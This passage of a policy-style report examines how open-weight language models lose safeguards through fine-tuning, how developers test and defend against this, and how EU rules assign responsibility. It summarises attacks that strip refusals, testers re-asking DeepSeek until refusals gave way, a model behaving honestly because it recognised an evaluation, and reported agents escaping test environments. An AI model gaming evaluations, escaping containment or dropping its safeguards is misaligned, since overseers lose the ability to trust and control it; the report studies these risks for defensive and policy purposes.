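*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) combines the two checks. An AI agent examines the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. To test the agent, the researchers recreated eight published attacks and five ordinary jobs through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. All eight attacks finished, so OpenAI's screening in 2025 did not stop them, unless the company had made an exception for the researchers.

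Stanford HAI, a research institute, argues in a policy brief that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Qi and colleagues' results support this for models that have just been fine-tuned. After that, the risks differ a great deal, because the vendor of a closed model can notice that a fine-tuned version is writing scams and switch it off.

### What a careful customer can do

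A customer that fine-tunes the weights itself has to replace the vendor's checks with its own. The simplest is to run the same set of harmful requests through the model before and after every training run, using the same written instructions both times. A customer that retrains every few months, as the insurer must, needs to repeat this check each time because the result can vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues repeatedly trained the same small Llama model on the same data with the same settings, and its score for complying with harmful requests ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 by chance alone.

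An average can also hide a serious failure, a problem that *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) addresses. If a model refused 300 of Qi and colleagues' requests but complied with all 30 about fraud, its average failure rate would be only 9%. The customer should therefore look at each category separately, especially those that matter in its business. Even if a model refuses all 330 requests, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be nearly 1%. Adding a few dozen open-ended questions would help catch emergent misalignment, and adding some harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether the model now refuses too readily.

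Customers can also try to prevent the loss during training or repair it afterwards. In the table, researchers tested their own proposals, except that the safety examples in the first two rows came from earlier work.

| Measure | Model | Harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning | With the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.8% | 19.7% |
| Mixing 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.8% | 22.1% |
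| Removing selected weights before fine-tuning | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.04 |
| Removing selected weights before fine-tuning | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.22 on the same scale | 0.15 |
| HyperSafe, a small network added after fine-tuning | Two model designs | 19–31% | Below 1% |

Customers can mix safety examples, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, into their training data without special software. In Qi and colleagues' test, this removed only about a third of the harmful answers, and doubling the number of examples didn't help. It left GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably less safe than before fine-tuning, when its rate of harmful answers was 5.5%. When the model was fine-tuned on the hundred deliberately harmful examples, the same method cut the rate from 91.8% to 23%. But this is of little use when customers fine-tune the weights themselves, since a customer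 who wants the refusals gone won't add them back.

Gentler training also helps preserve safeguards. Qi and colleagues and *DataRx* both found that safety depends on the size of each adjustment to the weights, and in Qi and colleagues' tests larger adjustments generally did more damage. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) changes the limits on training as it proceeds, to guard against a loss of safety. On a school mathematics dataset, its models consistently complied with fewer harmful requests than models trained in the ordinary way, and solved the problems about as well.

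Han and Takahashi's remedy works on a finished derivative and needs no training. They compare the original model's activations on different kinds of request, extract the direction associated with safe behaviour, and package it as a small add-on that fits every derivative of that model. On the Llama derivatives, it raised the safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 they had lost, with little effect on general ability. It also made the Qwen derivatives safer, but it increased unnecessary refusals and reduced general ability more than it did on Llama. The add-on can help people who want their model to be safe, but it is easy to remove, and Han and Takahashi don't claim that it would withstand an attacker.

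A filter is a separate program that checks requests, answers or both, so fine-tuning the main model doesn't affect it. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, has 12 billion weights. At two bytes each, they would take up 24 gigabytes, so the insurer could run the filter on the same H200 chip as its small Qwen model. *HyperSafe* tested Llama Guard 4 on three collections of harmful prompts. It missed 6.5% and 6.7% of the prompts in two of them and 53.6% in the third. *HyperSafe*'s own add-on missed almost nothing, but it had trained on other examples from the third collection, and the comparison comes from the paper that proposes the add-on.

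A filter and a weakened model can still stop more harmful requests together than either does alone. If the fine-tuned model answers 25% of harmful requests, the filter misses 6.6%, and the two fail independently, then about 1.7% of harmful requests get an answer. With a filter that misses 53.6%, the figure is about 13%. In practice the failures probably overlap, because an unusually phrased request may get past both, so a customer should test the whole system rather than multiply the two rates.

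How much of this is worth doing depends on who can reach the model. A chatbot for the insurer's customers needs most of it. The claims model needs less because it only reads letters, though a letter could contain text written to manipulate it. For that model, the insurer can use a simpler filter than any of these, with software that rejects every output that isn't a claim record with a known claim type, a valid date and a policy clause that exists.

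## What can a developer do before the weights leave its hands?

Because a developer can't recall or correct published weights, it has to finish its safety work before release. It can attack its own model to see how much harm an attacker could do with it, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model to resist tampering. It can also let outsiders test the model and hold the weights back if the results are bad.

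### Worst-case fine-tuning

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often a model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that refusal rates describe the model as released, which an attacker can change. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, they fine-tuned it to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

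OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They worked on a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model, using the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. For biology, they also trained it to search the web while it worked and gave it specialist data, some of it private to OpenAI. They then compared the result with OpenAI's closed o3 with its refusals removed, which stood for what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

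| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
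| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failures in protocols that experts wrote from their own laboratory work | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They then tested it on professional-level challenges held out from training and on five simulated computer networks. Training raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed an attack on any of the networks without hints.

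The gain was small partly because the original model had no refusals to remove on these tasks. It also had web access but didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts. It mostly failed by misjudging time limits, misusing its tools and abandoning good approaches too early. OpenAI had already spent a great deal of training on these general weaknesses. Extra attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional ones. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably expose someone attacking a live system.

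OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability already available in open-weight models. It says the findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### Weaknesses of the gpt-oss study

OpenAI designed the attack, chose the threshold for danger and wanted to release the model. It described its methods only in outline, to avoid helping attackers, and kept the fine-tuned models private, so nobody else can repeat the study exactly. SecureBio's tests are a partial outside check on the biology results.

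A failed attack also shows less than a successful one, because a better attack may exist. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that none of their cyber examples involved undiscovered flaws in real software, and that they gave the model only simple tools. They also didn't continue pretraining on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. The cyber result may hold up least well over time, because better software around a model can make up for poor time management and clumsy tool use. If somebody writes that software, OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss.

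The significance of the comparison with o3 depends on how far o3 was from being dangerous. Under its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, but in July 2025, a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, it treated ChatGPT Agent as High. A model about as capable as o3 may therefore not have been far from the threshold.

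A different flaw probably exaggerates how much more dangerous gpt-oss was than other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model towards harm, then compared it with the others as released.

Despite these weaknesses, the test can show roughly what an attacker could do once the refusals are gone, and refusal rates can't.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Worst-case fine-tuning measures a danger without reducing it. If a model never learns the dangerous facts, removing its refusals gives an attacker much less. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this idea.

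Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered the text for some of them in two stages. First, a program passed any document containing fewer than two words from a list associated with biological threats, which was about 92% of the main training text. Then a small classifier read the remaining documents and judged whether they were about dangerous topics or ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed words. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

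The standard test of the effect, WMDP-Bio, asks multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself harmful. Anyone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the four answers side by side.

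The filtered models did far worse than an unfiltered model on these questions, scoring at the level of random guessing on the second version, but they did about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attack throughout 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal calculations on dangerous subjects.

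But 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which comes to about $100 at the rental price of $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues say that running it for longer would add little to the cost, and they think good data would cost an attacker more than the computing. Even the relatively harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

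Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This weakness matters less for material that anyone can find with a search engine, since an attacker could read it without the model. It may even help legitimate users, such as a vaccine laboratory that would struggle to fine-tune the missing biology back into a filtered model but could put the relevant papers in its prompts.

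Filtering training data may not work for every danger. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. By that reasoning, hacking skills would be hard to filter out, because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which customers want.

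OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered the pretraining text for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from OpenAI's closed o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove almost all of the relevant text, and a model may learn a subject nearly as well from half the text. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore of little use unless the developer also reports how much it removed and how it tested the result.

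The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small and not competitive with others of their size. Muse Spark Open has more than a hundred times as many weights, and these experiments don't show whether a model that large could work out missing facts from what it still knows.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer that has already pretrained its model can try to make later fine-tuning fail. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. At each step, the software makes a simulated attack on the model by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. It then measures how harmful the attacked version has become and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Written as a quantity for training to reduce, this is:

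average harm after simulated attacks + λ × loss of ordinary ability

The second part keeps the model useful, and λ sets how much that part counts. A large λ protects ordinary ability but reduces resistance.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other groups soon found that TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien's team left it out of their own comparisons partly for these reasons and partly because it takes so much computing power.

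Other defences like TAR have also withstood less fine-tuning than their inventors reported. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which inventors often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood several hundred. Inventors can simulate only some attacks and test only some settings, and attackers can keep trying others.

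In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge, since an attacker gains little from a damaged model. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR, and for these the researchers used the weights that the defences' inventors had published.

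Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The worst result for each model was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 of how willingly and specifically it answers harmful requests. These results came from hundreds of attempts, so a defence could still slow down a less persistent attacker. But a developer that publishes weights has to expect persistent attackers, and once one of them uploads a working copy, others can use it.

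A newer method, SEAM (2025), tries to make a model worse at ordinary tasks if an attacker fine-tunes it towards harm. During training, it looks at two directions in which the weights could move, one that would make the model more harmful and one that would improve its ordinary ability, and pushes them towards being opposite.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got models protected by the defences TAR and SEAM to comply with 16% to 96% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the test, without fine-tuning them (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*). Their own addition to these defences lowers the success rates by 10 to 20%. Their explanation is that the defences suppress dangerous knowledge without removing it, which is also an argument for data filtering.

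A developer can still use tamper-resistant training as one safeguard among several, but on the evidence so far, it shouldn't treat the training as a reason to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

### What Meta reports for Muse Spark Open

Meta says Muse Spark Open showed strong safeguards in the categories Meta measured after extra safety training. The model met the release thresholds in Meta's Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which covers the most severe risks. Meta published detailed results in the model card, a document that accompanies the weights, and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

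When the report comes out after the weights, outside experts may still find a weakness in Meta's tests, but Meta can no longer act on their advice by keeping the model closed.

Meta couldn't simply reuse its assessments of the closed versions of Muse Spark for Muse Spark Open, which has to meet Meta's thresholds without the safeguards that surround the closed models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) judged the first Muse Spark acceptable for release in the company's own assistant, partly because of those safeguards. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* rates another version "moderate or lower risk" when it runs inside that assistant.

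Meta also said that filtering the pretraining data was part of the reason the closed Muse Spark refuses requests about biological and chemical weapons. If Meta pretrained Muse Spark Open on similarly filtered text, that protection would be harder to undo than the extra safety training. In the announcement, Meta doesn't mention data filtering or say whether it tested the model by fine-tuning it towards harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Without such a test, even strong refusals wouldn't show what an attacker could turn the model into.

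The announcement names no outside tester either. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, examined a near-final version of the closed Muse Spark and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. The model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. If the open version does the same, its safety scores may overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

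### Tests by governments

Government institutes have supplied much of the independent evidence on the cyber abilities of open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5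 from November 2025. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the tasks AISI gave it, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. CAISI (2026) published the preliminary results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code.

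| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws turned into full control of the program | Average steps completed on The Last Ones | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | Not reported | 11 of 32 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Most capable closed models | Higher than K3 | 20 of 41 on average | 28.5 of 32 | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

K3 was well behind the best closed models, which the testers ran with their outer safeguards switched off. But it finished the simulated attack once, which only closed models had done before in these tests. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so a real target would be harder to attack. K3's own safeguards didn't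 stop it from attempting the attacks.

TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack* reports that Moonshot published the weights anyway. The testers had called their work preliminary, and they ran only some cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also couldn't fine-tune K3 before its release unless Moonshot gave them the means, so their scores may understate what someone with the weights can achieve.

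A developer that sells access to a model before publishing its weights could use the interval for fuller tests. It could privately lend the weights to an institute such as AISI for the institute to try worst-case fine-tuning.

Governments don't test every model, and cyber ability is only one of the risks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading closed models on capability but far behind them on safety.

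### Marginal risk

Developers usually argue that an open-weight model adds little to what people can already do with other models and tools, and rarely claim that it is harmless. The danger that a release adds is called its marginal risk. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier products because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after the release.

The argument is sound in simple cases. If anyone can already download a model that is better at planning cyberattacks and just as easy to run, a weaker one gives attackers nothing new. Meta could partly make this argument for Muse Spark Open, since Lambert ranks two Chinese open-weight models above it in general ability.

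Judging a model by how much risk it adds to what is already available fails when every developer compares its model with the latest release. Suppose a model that scores 60 on some test would give a novice real help in causing harm, and the best open-weight model scores 48. One developer releases a model that scores 51 and says, correctly, that three points is a small addition. Three more developers each make the same comparison with the latest model and release at 54, 57 and 60. Each describes its own step accurately, but together they add 12 points and reach the score at which a model would help a novice cause harm. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk, meaning what a model can do regardless of its rivals.

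Measuring every release against a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model on a given date, would show all 12 points. An absolute limit at 60 would stop the last release even if it added only one point. The step from GLM-5.2 to K3 shows why developers need both. K3 scored only eight points higher on ExploitBench, which a developer might call incremental, but it could also complete a whole simulated attack.

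The argument that others will publish anyway becomes circular when it relies on releases that haven't happened yet. Suppose two companies each have an unreleased model scoring 60, while the best public model scores 48. Each says that holding back would achieve nothing because the other will publish. If both publish on the same day, neither takes responsibility for the 12-point increase, although it would not have happened if both had waited. The argument is valid only for a company whose decision doesn't affect the other's. An American developer might be right that Moonshot would publish K3 whatever it did, but it would need evidence about Moonshot's plans, and Moonshot could be making the same assumption about the American developer.

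Timing matters even if a rival really will publish. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for companies to use the best closed models to find and fix their weaknesses. If a developer publishes a model three months before an equal one would have appeared, it shortens that gap, which AISI estimates at four to seven months, by three months.

Developers may also choose the wrong comparison. A closed model with the same test score isn't equivalent to a downloadable one, because its vendor can block requests and close accounts. When Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals to represent what attackers could already get, they in effect assumed that attackers could completely bypass its safeguards. To the extent those safeguards work, gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison suggests.

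Test scores also don't measure cost. On tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved every time, AISI found that V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the cheaper model. A release can therefore make an ability affordable to many more people even if it doesn't raise the best available score.

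Some people apply the same reasoning to closed models. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that freely available models had caught up enough that there was little point debating who should have access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. AISI's results a month later don't support that for cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before Mythos Preview, and K3 remained well short of the leaders.

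If open-weight models trail closed ones by AISI's four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, released in April, would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against this kind of forecast, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances that open-weight developers may not match as quickly.

Wallace and colleagues think that even small open-weight models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace. Once one developer releases such a model, every later developer will have a comparable release to cite, so a policy based only on marginal risk would restrain at most the first developer.

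## Who is responsible for a model after a customer has changed it?

When a customer fine-tunes downloaded weights, both the original developer and the customer have shaped the resulting model, and neither knows everything about how it was made. The European Union has detailed rules on what each must do. American states have mostly regulated the largest developers, and private contracts tend to leave the risk with whoever changed the model last.

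### The duties of a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces these duties through its AI Office and explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

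The Commission classifies models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. Models with about a billion weights typically reach that figure. Copying a model's weights onto a customer's own servers counts as putting the model on the market, even if the vendor doesn't publish it.

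Every provider of such a model has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their products
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test the model for misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate smaller models too.

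A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards. This rule suits open-weight models because a customer can remove a model's refusals but can't easily remove the abilities behind them.

### The open-source exemption

A developer is exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training content, because publishing weights reveals little about either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the exemption never covers models with systemic risk. Publishing the weights makes a model more transparent, which is a reason to require less documentation,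 but it doesn't make the model safer.

A developer qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The licence may require credit, and may forbid particular uses for safety reasons if the restrictions are proportionate and non-discriminatory. The Commission is more lenient here than the Open Source Initiative. But a developer loses the exemption if it allows only research use, limits the number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses.

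A developer also loses the exemption by charging for the model. The European Commission counts a model as paid if academics use it for free but businesses pay, if anyone above a certain size pays, or if customers must buy support to get access. Demanding users' personal data has the same effect, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. Developers may still sell optional services and premium versions. Meta can therefore sell Muse Wonder without affecting the exemption for Muse Glimmer, and Thinking Machines can charge for Tinker.

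### Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3

The table applies these conditions to four licences, leaving systemic risk aside for the moment.

| Model | Relevant terms | Does the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Inkling | Apache 2.0, with optional paid training | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts above $20m in revenue need an agreement with Moonshot | Almost certainly not |
| Muse Spark Open | Sellers of access above $20m need a separate licence from Meta | Almost certainly not |

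K3's display clause might be acceptable on its own, since it resembles a duty to credit the author. The hosting clause is the problem, and Moonshot's revenue-sharing deals make it worse, because the Commission treats payment above a certain scale as monetisation. Meta's use policy might also be acceptable as a safety restriction, but its revenue threshold very probably wouldn't be.

The licences may make no difference if both models carry systemic risk. The guidelines include a formula for estimating training compute:

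operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their weights at once. For a model that uses only some of its weights at a time, counting only those gives a rough equivalent. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion at a time. If Meta trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as the developers of two small models in the Commission's examples did, pretraining took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Reinforcement learning and the computing used to generate private synthetic data also count, so the total could well exceed the threshold.

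K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If it uses 3% of them at a time, as Kimi K2.5 does, training it on the same number of tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Both estimates depend on an assumed token count, but they suggest that K3 is probably above the Act's threshold and Muse Spark Open is close to it. TechCentral.ie notes that if Meta's model is above the threshold, all the Act's requirements would apply to it, whatever its licence.

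A small model trained to imitate a large one has an advantage here, because the Commission doesn't count the computing that went into the large one toward the small one's total. Muse Glimmer's total therefore excludes the computing that went into Muse Spark, the closed model it learned from.

### When a customer becomes the provider

The Commission calls a company that changes someone else's model a downstream modifier. The modifier becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

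If a base model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold for a customer to become a provider by fine-tuning it is 10²⁵ operations. A customer that uses 10²² operations is at a thousandth of that threshold, so it doesn't become a provider.

If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold.

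| What the modifier knows about the base model | Line for the modification |
|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ |
| It carries systemic risk, compute unknown | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| It carries no systemic risk, compute unknown | About 3.3 × 10²² |

The fallback threshold is usually stricter than the one based on the model's actual training compute. A customer who uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the model in the first row stays below the threshold if the developer has published its training compute, but exceeds the fallback if the developer has kept that figure secret. Developers who disclose little can therefore create legal work for their customers.

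Under the Commission's formula, the insurer's claims model is far below every threshold. Training the 27-billion-weight Qwen model on the insurer's 78 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the lowest fallback threshold. Because fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, the insurer can also compare token counts directly. It would reach the main threshold only by training on roughly a third as much text as the original developer used.

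Cursor says it used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the base model, which is nine times the European Commission's threshold for becoming a provider. If Cursor counts computing the way the Commission does and offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is very likely a provider.

Cursor may be the provider of a model with systemic risk, because the Commission includes the compute used to train the starting weights in the total. If Moonshot used more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations on Kimi K2.5, the total for Composer 2 passes the 10²⁵ threshold. By the same formula, training Kimi K2.5 on about 13 trillion tokens would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

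A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the base model already posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the extra duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. The Commission expects few modifiers to become providers today, and more to do so as companies spend more on adapting models.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the one-third threshold applies only to downstream companies, and that later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model. HUMAIN's Arabic model is hard to classify under these rules. MiniMax built the base and did the further training, which suggests that the result is still MiniMax's model. But HUMAIN commissioned the model and released it, which fits the Act's definition of a provider.

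A company can also become a provider without training anything. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, as Tencent did for Hunyuan-A13B, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU takes over the provider's duties. A company that did this with Hunyuan-A13B would also be breaking Tencent's licence.

### What the one-third line misses

The Commission chose compute as its measure because more training usually changes more of what a model can do. But removing safeguards takes almost no compute, as Qi and colleagues showed by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples. Training a model the size of Muse Spark Open on ten examples of 500 tokens each, repeated five times, would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly two billionths of the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk.

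The Commission could still classify such a customer as a provider, because the compute figure is only an indication and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, describes the assessment as case by case. But the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third compute threshold. A customer that relied on this would have a strong argument against being unexpectedly classified as a provider.

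Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers from the guidelines that the original provider remains responsible for compliance when a modification falls below the compute threshold. It notes a likely exception for a licensee that markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. A software firm that sells a lightly fine-tuned model under its own brand might therefore be a provider, however little compute it used.

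The Commission transfers duties above the line because it considers that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications change the risk. This supports Orrick's inference, since small modifications are more predictable. Research since 2023 has shown that small modifications can remove a model's refusals, so a developer of a model with systemic risk should expect this and include it in its risk assessment. If the Commission takes that view, worst-case fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI did with gpt-oss could become part of a legal duty.

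### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An order to withdraw an open-weight model could end only official downloads and sales.

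The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content or taken part in informal talks. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026) reports in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission named none of them.

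The Commission is also examining closed-model developers. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, over AI agents that had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. The report relies on unnamed people, and a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the Commission had received the replies on 24 November and had imposed no penalty.

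None of these actions concerns a model that a customer changed. The AI Office prefers to talk to companies first and uses formal powers when that fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Hugging Face's count of Qwen derivatives alone comes to more than 4,000 models per person, so the unit can realistically supervise only developers and a few large modifiers.

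Customers can help with enforcement. A company that builds a model into its own product has a legal right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, for instance over missing documentation. The right is less useful to companies that build on an exempt open-source model, because its developer doesn't have to give them that documentation.

Developers can also show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Arab48 reports that Mistral has signed it, and TechCentral.ie reports that Meta refused. A company that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission how else it complies, and can expect more requests for information, including about later changes to its models.

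### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law would not cover the base model in the earlier example, whose training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

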